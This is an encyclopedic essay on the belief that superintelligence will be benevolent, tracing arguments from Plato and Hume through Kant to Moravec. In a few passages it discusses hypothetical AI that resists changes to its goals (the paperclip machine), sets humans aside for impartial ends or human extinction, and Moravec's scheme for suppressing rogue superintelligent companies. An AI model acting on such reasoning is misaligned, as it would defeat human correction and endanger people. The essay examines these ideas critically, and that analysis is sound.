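# The belief that superintelligence will be benevolent: its history, its arguments and its critics

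## What the belief claims and the forms it takes

Many people who build artificial intelligence, or write about its future, have believed that a machine far more intelligent than any human would also be good, or would at least treat humans well. The exact form of this belief, the benevolence claim, is that a superintelligence would be good because it is intelligent, without anyone having to make it so. Roboticist Hans Moravec and inventor Ray Kurzweil gave technologists related reasons for optimism in their books of the 1980s and 1990s. Members of internet mailing lists argued over the claim in the late 1990s, and founders of AI companies have voiced versions of it since. The underlying idea is far older than computers. Plato and several Enlightenment philosophers linked knowledge to virtue, but David Hume rejected this link, arguing that reason only serves the passions. Today the claim's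 main opponents defend the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

The philosopher Leonard Dung observed in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that if a superintelligence necessarily had good goals, nobody would need to worry about harm from it. The work researchers are doing to give powerful AI systems the right goals would then be unnecessary.

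### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a mind far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, including social skills, scientific creativity and "general wisdom". A single system that did better physics than the best physicists and negotiated better than the best diplomats would meet part of this definition. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are not single intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community".

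The words "general wisdom" leave some room for argument, because a wise person in the ordinary sense knows what is worth wanting as well as how to get it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses a narrower notion of intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Someone who takes "superintelligence" to include wisdom in the ordinary sense has already accepted part of the claim that it will be benevolent.

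Benevolence depends on motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* distinguishes beneficence, which covers actions and rules that aim to benefit others, from benevolence, the character trait of someone disposed to act that way. Someone can be disposed to help for selfish reasons, so here the word has the narrower meaning of caring about the good of others for its own sake. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheats lose customers isn't benevolent in this sense, but one who runs after a tourist to return a lost wallet, expecting nothing, is. The word "altruism" is similarly ambiguous. In the strict sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, an altruist wants to benefit another for that other's sake, but people also use the word for any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive, including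 a mother bear defending her cubs.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. If a woman saves money to see Japan, saving is an instrumental goal and seeing Japan is a final goal, or closer to one. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom noted that humans seem to value their own survival for its own sake. An artificial agent might not, but it might still try to survive because it can usually do more to achieve its goals if it still exists.

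Moral realism, at its core, is the view that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) illustrates this with two sentences, one about Nigel's moral obligation to keep his promise and one about Nyx, a black cat. Realists think that both report facts, and that Nigel can really have the obligation just as Nyx can really be black. Some of their opponents think that moral sentences express attitudes instead of reporting facts. Others think that moral sentences are meant to report facts, but that there are no moral facts to report. Many realists add that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Arguments about superintelligence usually need this addition, because they involve a machine discovering something that all of humanity may have got wrong. Realism doesn't settle which moral claims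 are true.

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. If a woman decides that she ought to keep a promise even though a stranger needs her help, she will feel some motivation to keep it, and if she changes her mind, her motivation will shift towards helping the stranger. Externalists accept that this usually happens, but they attribute it to a further desire that people happen to have, such as the desire to be moral. The two sides disagree about the "amoralist", a person who appears to make moral judgments but is wholly unmoved by them. Externalists see no contradiction in such a person, while internalists reply that the amoralist is insincere or does not really understand the moral words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), present-day internalists claim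 only that moral judgment brings *some* motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh and which depression or weakness of will can defeat.

### Guarantee, tendency and happy accident

People assert the benevolence claim at three different strengths, and they often move between them in the course of one conversation.

The strongest form of the belief is that intelligence guarantees goodness. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) described the possibility that, by some unknown principle of nature, any sufficiently intelligent creature discovers objective morality and acts on it. In his experience, many people new to the subject suggest something similar. He guessed that no such principle exists, but did not find the idea implausible enough to rule out. Dung sets out a more rigorous philosophical version in order to criticise it. If moral truths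 exist and a good enough thinker can know them, a superintelligence would know them. If a strong form of internalism is also true, it could not sincerely judge that it ought to do something without being moved to do it. Because the claim covers every possible superintelligence, a single coherent case of a brilliant and wicked one would refute it.

A weaker version holds that intelligence tends towards goodness. The best-developed proposal of this kind is the philosopher Peter Railton's, as reconstructed by Dung. Railton suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethical considerations may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as one sign of this. If the two kinds of learning do share a basis, a machine with high general intelligence would ordinarily acquire both, and an engineer could not easily remove the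 ethical part without damaging the rest. Railton does not deny that someone could build an immoral superintelligence. His proposal concerns what to expect by default, so one counterexample would not refute it.

The third version is that the way people now build AI happens to make it good, which has little to do with intelligence as such. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares present AI development to the domestication of animals: designers, consumers and regulators decide which systems survive, and they favour friendly, cooperative ones that do not harm their users. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) similarly notes that older writing on AI risk imagined machines pursuing arbitrary and barely comprehensible goals, and that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are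 not like that, though they carry risks of their own. If the method of building AI changed, or buyers came to prefer ruthless systems, this version would give no reason to expect a kind machine. It belongs with the other two because its holders also think nobody has to solve a separate problem of making AI good, since ordinary training and commerce take care of it.

### Two neighbouring claims

Someone can be confident that a superintelligence will be good and still reject the benevolence claim, if the confidence rests on the people building it, as it does in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to surpass humans in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. He also thought that a machine with friendliness as its top goal would keep that goal, because a true friend does not set out to become someone who wishes you harm. These views resemble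 the benevolence claim, but in his account the friendliness has to come from the designers, who choose the machine's original motivations and may choose badly. The same paper describes a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal.

The belief also differs from the claim that AI will bring great wealth and health, which concerns ability rather than motive. Bostrom listed disease, poverty, environmental destruction and ageing among the things that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate. But a machine could cure cancer on its owners' orders while caring about nobody, and Bostrom warned that its creators might build it to serve only themselves. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) disputes the promised benefits without addressing motive. It challenges the argument that humanity should accept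 worse climate change in the short term for the sake of a superintelligence that will then repair the damage. It concludes that we lack sufficient reason to think that a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close enough to justify taking substantial risks to build it.

### Good, good to humans, good for the universe

The word "good" in the benevolence claim has three senses. A mind is good, without qualification, if it cares about others for their own sake and tries to do what is right. It is good *to humans* if humans fare well under it. It is good *for the universe* if the universe as a whole contains more of value because of it, by whatever standard one adopts.

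Imagine a superintelligence that cares about every being capable of feeling and gives none of them special weight. It works out that the land and energy that keep one human alive could support a thousand digital minds, each happier than the human. It concludes that humans use too many resources and reassigns those resources. This requires no malice or programming mistake. Under a strictly impartial ethics the mind is good, and it has been good for the universe because total happiness has risen enormously, but it has been terrible to humans. Conversely, a machine whose only final goal was to serve humanity, a goal Bostrom thought entirely possible, might look after people very well and be indifferent to the suffering of every other creature.

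In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would follow if the true morality were a form of utilitarianism on which the right act is always the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine acting on it might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not an efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would all probably die. Bostrom preferred a compromise that set aside the Milky Way for humanity and its descendants and left some hundred billion other galaxies to the hedonium. He thought this was consistent with giving morality great weight, but Häggström doubted it. On illustrative figures, the preserve would let 10²⁴ beings thrive in our galaxy where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived, and on the utilitarian premise that loss would far outweigh every wrong ever done on Earth.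 Häggström nevertheless admitted to sharing Bostrom's preference, so both leaned towards what was good for humans over what the supposed true morality required.

*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), imagines a superintelligence that doesn't compete with humans for resources and fully respects their interests. The machine studies conscious life on Earth and finds that living creatures suffer far more than they can recognise, because evolution has biased them towards existing. Since nobody suffers from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. Metzinger offered this as a thought experiment and attached no probability to it. He also denied that it depends on moral realism, since the machine only tries to make our own values consistent. The case complicates the second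 sense of "good", because the machine thinks it is being good to humans and nearly all humans would disagree.

Writers disagree about how to respond to the possibility that a morally good superintelligence would end humanity. Dung writes in a footnote that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Others find the possibility alarming. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* disputes the assumption that correct values must be friendly to humans, because superintelligences might converge on a higher purpose to which humans are irrelevant, and even a machine designed to be friendly might eventually disregard us to pursue it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarians at AI companies, warns that impartial concern for machine welfare could lead them to risk human survival.

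The third sense is also ambiguous because people measure the good of the universe differently. Utilitarians count wellbeing. According to AI Frontiers, accelerationists want more intelligence, complexity and energy use, and some regard superhuman AI as humanity's rightful heir. When asked about AI causing human extinction, the computer scientist Richard Sutton replied that it would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back". Someone with that standard and someone worried about their grandchildren can both hope for a "good" superintelligence while wanting opposite outcomes.

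### Seven recurring arguments

Seven arguments for expecting a good outcome, some of them for the benevolence claim itself and others for a close relative of it, recur across the decades:

- The argument from moral truth holds that a superintelligence would discover what is right and therefore do it.
- According to the argument from cooperation, a superintelligence would see that treating others well pays.
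- The argument from empathy starts from the idea that full understanding of other minds includes sharing their interests, so that a mind that understood everyone would care about everyone.
- On the argument from descent, intelligent machines are humanity's children, and will carry on our values or deserve to replace us.
- The argument from merging predicts that humans will join with the machines, leaving no separate party to fear.
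- Supporters of the argument from curiosity expect a mind that seeks to understand the universe to preserve humans because they are interesting.
- The argument from training holds that a model that learns from human writing takes on human values along with its abilities.

These arguments lead to different conclusions. Supporters of the argument from cooperation say a machine would have a reason to treat humans well whether or not it cared about them. Curiosity could also give a machine a motive to keep humans around, even without any concern for their welfare. The argument from descent can succeed on its own terms in a future with no humans. *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) presents the version of the argument from empathy that the philosopher David Pearce defends. In this version, an intelligence is "full-spectrum" only if it can understand every subjective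 point of view, including those of animals as much as those of humans, and the argument does not imply any special friendship toward humans.

The argument from moral truth is the oldest. It has roots in Greek philosophy, and in the late 1990s people on mailing lists began disputing whether it applied to machines. Moravec made the argument from descent prominent with his book *Mind Children* in 1988, and Kurzweil did the same for the argument from merging with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and its successor in 2005. The argument from cooperation was familiar in debates about AI by the end of the 2000s, and Pearce introduced the argument from empathy to them in the early 2010s. Elon Musk popularised the argument from curiosity in 2023, the year he founded the AI company xAI. The argument from training gained a following after late 2022, when chatbots trained on vast amounts of human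 writing came into everyday use.

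## Reason as the source of goodness, from Plato to the Enlightenment

### Plato and Aristotle on knowing and doing

The argument from moral truth goes back to dialogues of the early fourth century BC in which Plato has his teacher Socrates claim that nobody knowingly does wrong. Most people disagreed then, and most still do. They say that a man can know he should stop drinking and drink anyway, because pleasure overcomes him. In *Protagoras*, Socrates complains that this view treats knowledge like a slave that any stronger force can drag about.

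Socrates first gets his listeners to agree that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. People call overindulgence bad only because it leads to disease and poverty, and they call surgery and military training good, though both hurt, because these lead to health and security. He then assumes that everyone pursues what they think is good. If pleasure is the good, then saying that a man knowingly did something bad because pleasure "overcame" him amounts to saying that good overcame him, which Socrates treats as absurd. It can only mean that the man accepted a large evil in exchange for a small good, which nobody who judged their sizes correctly would do. Someone who drinks too much misjudges them because tonight's pleasure is near and next year's illness is distant, and near things look bigger. An "art of measurement" that corrected for distance would save him. Socrates concludes that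 what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

Plato's *Meno* gives a shorter argument that doesn't depend on the theory of pleasure. Socrates considers a man who wants something bad. If the man mistakes it for something good, he really wants a good thing. If he knows it is bad, he knows it will harm him and make him miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable.

In both arguments "bad" means bad for the person choosing. A tyrant who measured his own pleasures and pains perfectly would satisfy everything Socrates has proved so far, and his subjects might be no better off. To get from good judgment to good treatment of others, Socrates needs a further premise, that injustice harms whoever commits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, he held that wrong actions damage the soul, which matters more to us than the body. In *Protagoras*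 he instead has the company agree that honourable actions are good and therefore pleasant, so a coward who avoids an honourable war must be ignorant of what is really dreadful. For the argument about the soul to apply to a superintelligence, the machine would need something like a soul that its own injustice could damage.

*Meno* also separates ability from virtue. Meno, the young man questioning Socrates, defines virtue as desiring good things and being able to get them. If everyone desires good things, people can differ only in ability, so virtue must be the ability to get goods such as health, gold and high office. Socrates asks whether a man who gets gold unjustly is virtuous, and Meno concedes that he is not.

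Scholars dispute whether Socrates accepted the conclusion in *Protagoras* or was only showing Protagoras, who taught virtue for a fee, what his own views implied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine presupposes a standard of knowledge at least as demanding as an expert's mastery of medicine or navigation. The doctrine becomes less informative as that standard gets stricter. If acting badly proves that a person never really knew better, no example could count against Socrates, and crediting a superintelligence with moral "knowledge" in this sense assumes that it will behave well.

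Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objected that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". Before his craving takes hold, the weak-willed man does not think he ought to give in, unlike the self-indulgent man, who thinks it right to take whatever pleasure is at hand. Aristotle's explanation was that someone can act against what he knows because he can have knowledge without using it. He can know which kinds of food are good for people and fail to apply this to the food in front of him. Anger or lust can put him in a state like sleep or drunkenness, in which he says the right words without grasping them, as a drunk recites the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. Aristotle still granted Socrates part of his case, because he concluded that passion overcomes only the man's grasp of the particular situation and not his knowledge in the full sense.

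A machine that never grew tired, hungry or angry might not suffer from weakness of will, so this reply may not apply to it. A distinction in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* applies better. Aristotle calls the ability to hit whatever target one sets oneself "cleverness", which deserves praise if the target is noble and is "mere smartness" if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires seeing what is worth aiming at, and Aristotle thought that only a good person could see this, since wicked people are mistaken about which ends to pursue. He thought Socrates was right that virtue involves wisdom but wrong that virtue is simply a kind of wisdom. Someone who accepts Aristotle's account can agree that a truly wise superintelligence would be good, but would have no reason to expect a clever one to become wise, because on this account wisdom cannot develop without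 goodness.

### Virtue as a product of progress

Plato and Aristotle had connected knowledge with virtue in individuals. Some eighteenth-century writers turned this connection into a theory of history, in which humanity would behave better as it learned more. The French mathematician Condorcet gave one of the boldest statements of the theory in *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, usually called the *Sketch*. He wrote it while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution, and it appeared in 1795, the year after he died in prison. He wrote that nature had joined "truth, happiness, and virtue" by an unbreakable chain.

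Condorcet thought that people most often act against the general good because they mistake their own interest. Even violent passions, he thought, come from habits based on a false calculation, or from not knowing how to resist a first impulse. Moral study would correct these errors and accustom people to examining their own conduct. He traced every crime and vicious habit to a country's laws, institutions or prejudices, and he expected better laws to bring each person's interest into line with everyone's, making virtue easier and temptation rarer. He also expected enlightened peoples to come to see war as the most terrible of crimes, and to understand that a nation cannot conquer others without losing its own freedom.

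Condorcet also considered whether progress might bring back misery, if better farming and better health let the population outgrow its means of living. He answered that by then reason would have advanced alongside the sciences, and people would understand that their duty was to give future beings happiness and not bare existence. He assumed that wisdom would keep pace with power, the very assumption a sceptic would question. He did not promise a perfect end state, however. The historian Keith Michael Baker (2004), who translated the last part of the *Sketch*, notes that "betterment" is usually closer to Condorcet's meaning than the English "perfectibility".

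Condorcet admitted that knowledge, liberty and virtue had appeared separately so often that people thought them incompatible. He thought they would become inseparable only when knowledge had reached a certain level in many nations at once and had spread through the whole population. Even then, he expected some people to remain far more gifted than others. Their superiority would exist for ordinary people "not as their enemy, but as their friend", because ordinary people would have enough education to judge their leaders and see through impostors. Condorcet's trust in superior minds therefore depended partly on everyone else's ability to check them, a condition that a superintelligence would not meet if no human could follow its reasoning.

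Jean-Jacques Rousseau had denied the connection more than forty years earlier. The Academy of Dijon had offered a prize for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had improved morals. Rousseau's *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts*, now known as the First Discourse, argued that the revival had corrupted them, and won the prize in 1750. Rousseau pointed to Egypt, Greece, Rome and Constantinople, which had grown learned and then weak, and contrasted them with Sparta and the early Romans, whom he thought virtuous and unlettered. He traced the sciences themselves to vices, with astronomy coming from superstition and geometry from greed. He argued that the sciences encouraged luxury and idleness and led society to reward talent over good conduct, and that polished manners helped people hide their true character. He thought nobody needed philosophy to be good, since anyone could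 hear the voice of conscience when the passions were quiet.

This is weak as history, because a society can grow learned and then decline without the learning causing the decline. Rousseau also exempted a few great minds, such as Newton, from his attack on learning, and wanted kings to take such people as advisers. But he saw that a more cultivated person might also have more to be vain about and be better at hiding their motives, a possibility for which Condorcet left little room.

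Condorcet's book is mainly a forecast. William Godwin, a former minister whose *Political Justice* (1793) was the founding work of philosophical anarchism, argued more fully that knowledge must improve conduct. In *The Voluntary Actions of Men Originate in Their Opinions*, a chapter of the 1798 edition, he says that a person acts voluntarily when he foresees a result and acts for the sake of it, which requires him to judge the result good or desirable. A man fills his glass because he thinks the wine will taste pleasant, cheer him up, or show goodwill to his company. Godwin concludes that every voluntary action comes from an opinion. He applies this even to a murderer, who may adopt and drop his plan fifty times in an hour but finds the case for killing most persuasive when he finally decides to do it.

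Godwin thought that opinions, unlike appetites, are open to argument. Every prejudice rests on some proposition, he believed, and a patient teacher with the truth on his side can refute these propositions one by one. He argued that "vice and weakness are founded upon ignorance and error", so truth can drive them out. He called truth "omnipotent", but only if a person has the evidence and keeps it in mind while acting, and he accepted that a comet or a conqueror like Attila could still wipe out what humanity had learned.

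Godwin's argument uses "good" to mean both what is pleasant or profitable to the person acting and what is morally right. The man pouring wine judges that it will be pleasant, and need not have any opinion about his duty. The murderer may judge correctly that killing his uncle will bring him an inheritance. Godwin has shown that such a man acts on an opinion, but he needs to show that the opinion is false and that evidence could correct it.

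Godwin's enlightened person would also not favor those close to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes his best-known example, a burning room from which you can save only one of two people. One is Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write a book of immense value to humanity, and the other is your mother, a chambermaid. Godwin argued that you should save Fénelon. A superintelligence with the same strict impartiality could be good and still not treat humans well.

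In 1800 Godwin withdrew the central step of his argument. He listed among the errors of *Political Justice* his failure to see that "feeling, and not judgment, is the source of human actions". He traced the mistake to the Calvinist teaching of his youth, which held that God saves or damns people solely according to whether their judgment is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he credited David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* with correcting the mistake. The revised editions gave feelings and family affection a much larger role in moral life, although the 1798 edition still described truth as omnipotent.

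### Hume's argument that reason alone moves no one

In the second book of the *Treatise* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. It can only direct an impulse that comes from somewhere else. On his account, reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers matters of fact, chiefly about causes and effects. A merchant who adds up his accounts learns how much he owes, but this leads him to pay only because he already wants to settle his debts and go on trading. In the same way, the discovery that fire burns matters to someone who minds pain. When we care about neither a cause nor its effect, learning how they are connected leaves us unmoved.

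It follows that reason cannot stop a passion either. Only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason cannot produce one. Hume explained the experience of reason mastering desire by distinguishing violent passions from calm ones. Calm passions, such as kindness to children and a general liking for what is good, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reasoning. On this account, a father who controls his temper for his son's sake does so because his kindness toward the boy is stronger than his anger.

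Hume also argued that a passion cannot be true or false. A belief represents the world and is false if it misrepresents it, but anger, in his view, represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or being over five feet tall does. People may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a false belief or when they have chosen means that will not work. For example, a man who wants to drink from a well stops wanting to when he learns that the water is poisonous. But he loses that desire because he also wants to live, and learning about the poison does not change his desire to live. New knowledge constantly changes people's instrumental goals, but Hume's argument gives no reason to expect it to change their final goals.

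Hume gave two examples of preferences that he thought involved no error of reasoning. One person would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, and another would choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort. The first example is better known, but Hume needed both to show that reason favors neither selfishness nor kindness.

In the third book, which followed in 1740, he applied this result to morality. His main argument is short:

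1. Moral judgments influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone has no such influence.
3. Moral judgments are therefore not conclusions of reason alone.

The first premise is close to motivational internalism, which supporters of the argument from moral truth also need. But Hume combined it with the claim that reason moves nobody, and inferred that reason does not discover moral truths by itself. Internalism therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Hume and these supporters, which is over whether recognising a truth can by itself move someone who had no relevant desire beforehand.

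Hume supported his answer with two examples. If wickedness were a relation that reason could detect, a young oak that overshadowed and killed its parent tree would be guilty of parricide, since the relation is the same as when a person kills a parent. If wickedness were an observable fact, we could find it by examining a murder. But we find only certain motives, movements and thoughts, and we don't find the vice until we look inward and notice our own disapproval.

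A moral realist can reply that reason discovers more than Hume allows. If there are also facts about what we have reason to do, and understanding them moves us, then the second premise of the short argument is false. Hume would ask for a case where such a fact moved someone who didn't already care about anything it was relevant to. Neither side can easily produce a neutral example, because people who act on a moral discovery nearly always cared about others or about doing right already.

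Hume thought that most people have real sympathy for others, and that reason makes this sympathy more effective by showing who needs help and how to give it. On this view, knowledge could make humanity behave much better, as Condorcet hoped, because people already have goodwill that it can direct. A superintelligence would need a source of goodwill other than reason, and Bostrom later drew on Hume in defending the orthogonality thesis.

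### Kant's moral law for every rational being

Immanuel Kant gave the most influential reply to Hume. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he argued that a moral law that holds without exception must rest on reason itself, not on facts about human nature, since other rational beings might have a different nature. The command not to lie therefore applies to every rational being, human or not. Kant's test for an action is whether you could will that everyone act on the same principle. A man who needs money considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. If everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them, and there would be no promises for him to exploit. Reason can therefore rule out a way of satisfying a desire, as well as calculate how to satisfy it.

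Kant also thought that reason could supply its own motive. He held that recognising the moral law produces respect for it, so the feeling does not have to exist beforehand. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he described a man whose ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could. Kant took this as evidence that awareness of duty can outweigh even the love of life. A follower of Hume would instead credit a calm passion for justice or shame at betraying the innocent. Kant conceded in the *Groundwork* that humans cannot explain *how* pure reason moves anyone.

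If Kant is right, the moral law applies to a rational superintelligence as much as to us. It requires each rational being to treat every other as an end and never merely as a means, so a superintelligence that obeyed it could not sacrifice us for a greater total of happiness. An essay published by Oxford University Press, which applies the dispute to machines, attributes to Kantians the view that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. It adds that a machine could be superbly effective at getting what it wants without having the conscious goals and plans of a rational agent, in which case convergence would not apply to it. Kant himself made the weaker claim that all rational beings are under the same law, which leaves open whether they obey it. He held that only a "holy will" such as God's conforms to the law by nature. Beings who also have inclinations receive the law as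 a command and can disobey it.

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant argued that human beings have a "radical evil" that does not come from ignorance. Godwin traced vice to ignorance in *Political Justice*, published the same year. An evil person in Kant's sense knows the moral law and even cares about it, but he puts his own happiness first and does right only as long as it doesn't interfere too much with that. Kant thought that this reversed order of priorities was universal in our species and that each person is nevertheless responsible for it. He held that more information could not correct it, because a person needs a revolution in his priorities.

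Kant goes further in a footnote to the same work. He remarks that, as far as we can see, a being's having reason does not guarantee that its reason can move it to act independently of inclination. The most rational being in the world might reflect brilliantly on how to get the most of what it wanted without even suspecting that a moral law existed. Kant, the philosopher most often invoked against Hume, therefore allows for a supremely intelligent being without morality. He thought that humans are different because we find the moral law present in ourselves, and that nobody could have deduced its presence from our intelligence.

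In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claimed that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, as long as they had understanding. Each devil wants everyone else to obey the law, because he needs its protection, but secretly wants to exempt himself. Their constitution has to make these selfish inclinations hold each other in check, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no evil intentions. Kant said that a good constitution might in time produce better morals, but that we should not expect the reverse.

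Kant's devils behave decently without being benevolent, as machines would according to the argument from cooperation, but only because they need common laws for their own preservation and can harm one another. A devil so powerful that the others could neither harm nor punish him would have no selfish reason to keep their law.

### Minds on other worlds

Long before anyone applied these ideas to thinking machines, writers applied them to superior beings elsewhere in the universe. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), the young Kant supposed that planets farther from the Sun are made of lighter, finer matter, and that minds in finer bodies think more quickly and clearly. The inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn would then be so far above us that they would see Newton as we see an ape. Kant wondered whether they could sin, since sinning might require a position halfway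 between wisdom and unreason. The inhabitants of the outer planets might be too wise to sin, and those nearest the Sun too dull to be responsible for their actions, which would leave Earth and perhaps Mars in the dangerous middle. Goodness follows from intelligence in this account because a clearer mind is less subject to the body's impulses. The argument fails without the assumption that the body is to blame for evil, which Kant had abandoned by 1793.

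The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky thought that perfected beings already controlled most of the universe. In *Monism of the Universe* (1925) he argued that every atom has some capacity to feel and that, over immense periods, each atom passes through one living creature after another. An atom that now belongs to a happy sage could later belong to a tortured animal. He believed that advanced beings understand this and so have a selfish reason to abolish suffering everywhere. In his account, they have settled countless worlds and painlessly ended primitive life there, leaving a few planets such as Earth to develop by themselves in the hope that something new and valuable will emerge.

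Tsiolkovsky, like Plato's Socrates, derives goodness from intelligence by way of self-interest, and his argument needs an equally large extra premise. He must assume that atoms feel and that I have a stake in what happens to my atoms after I die. Otherwise, his reasoning gives a powerful being no motive to care about anyone else's pain. Even on his own assumptions, the perfected beings do good for the universe but end the lives they judge not worth continuing.

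The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin made God the source of goodness. His *The Phenomenon of Man* appeared in 1955, after his death, because his superiors in the Church had refused to let him publish it. Teilhard held that matter tends to become more complex over time, and that consciousness grows with complexity. He thought human thought now formed a layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. He expected minds to draw closer together until they converged on the "Omega Point", a supreme centre of consciousness where love would unite them while each remained a distinct person. He argued that Omega must already exist, beyond time and space, in order to attract minds towards it, and he identified it with the God of Christianity, so he was not predicting that intelligence alone would lead to love. He also accepted that evil might grow along with good, and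 that humanity might split between those who turn towards Omega and those who refuse. The zoologist Peter Medawar, reviewing the book in 1961, attacked it as metaphysics passed off as science. Without the theology, little remains of the argument except the observation that complex animals tend to have richer minds, which is not evidence that they are kinder.

The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a technological civilization must control its aggression to survive for long. In 1983 he and William Newman published *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a reply to the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler had argued that an advanced civilization would by now have filled the galaxy with self-copying probes and that, since we see none, we are probably alone. Sagan and Newman answered that every technological society at some point acquires weapons that can destroy it, and that those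 that cannot control their aggression destroy themselves soon afterwards, long before they could spread through much of the galaxy. In their view, the societies that last have learned to live with other groups in mutual respect, so the only civilizations old enough to colonise the galaxy would be the least inclined to do so.

In this account, intelligence removes the aggressive by giving them the weapons to destroy themselves, rather than by making anyone good. The reasoning resembles natural selection, and it does not depend on moral truth, God or any theory of motivation. But a society could also survive in other ways. One faction could conquer all its rivals before the worst weapons arrived, and then keep the peace by force. Or its members could learn to respect one another and feel nothing for outsiders, as many human societies have done. The argument also applies only to rivals able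 to destroy each other, so a superintelligence with no equals could survive indefinitely without having to outgrow aggression.

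## Moravec and Kurzweil: machines as descendants of humanity

Sagan and Newman expected selection among civilizations to leave only the peaceful ones. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected selection to favour machines over people, and he welcomed it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "artificial progeny" have replaced it. Humans inherit culture as well as genes, he argued, and store more and more of that culture outside their bodies, above all in computers. Each year machines do more to maintain it. Once they can repair, copy and improve themselves, they can pass culture from one generation to the next without people, and human DNA will have lost an evolutionary race to a new kind of competitor.

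Moravec found this hopeful because he cared more about minds than about bodies. When someone dies, their genes usually survive in children and relatives, but much of what they learned disappears. Machines would not have to lose such knowledge. He compared the machines of the 1980s to newborns that need a parent's constant attention, and expected them to mature within a century.

### Tame robots on Earth, wild ones in space

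Moravec's detailed forecast is darker than his reputation for extreme optimism suggests. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of Moravec for *Wired* magazine, the science fiction author Vernor Vinge said that Moravec put the other technological optimists to shame.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. The first would run fixed programs and have roughly the brainpower of a reptile. The second would learn from reward and punishment, and the third would rehearse its actions in a simulated world before trying them. The fourth, arriving between 2030 and 2040, would reason as well as people do. In these later machines, powerful reasoning programs would make the plans, but much simpler "conditioning modules" would determine which outcomes the machine liked. One module might penalise a robot for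 bumping into things, and another might respond when its owner said "bad!" Because this design separates a robot's goals from its reasoning, a better reasoner would not automatically have better goals.

Robots would then take over the economy. Moravec saw that people without wages could not buy what the robots made. He expected voters to respond by taxing robot-run companies and paying everyone a pension, with the retirement age gradually falling "towards birth". Robots would not get the vote. He thought people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build a robot that enjoyed its role, much as evolution produced the worker castes of social insects.

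Each company would also have laws built into its character. Moravec imagined an elaborate version of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, perhaps including all of corporate law. Companies built this way would not want to cheat, though they might interpret the laws creatively, and people would need time to correct the wording. An accident or a malicious person could still produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence. Moravec therefore wanted "police" clauses that would make the other companies suppress it, by force if necessary, and antitrust clauses that would make any company that grew too large split up.

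Moravec worried at least as much about people who turned themselves into machines. A company would have laws built in, but nothing would restrain a person who became enormously powerful by replacing their brain and body with better and better hardware. His compromise allowed people to improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal status as a human, their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space.

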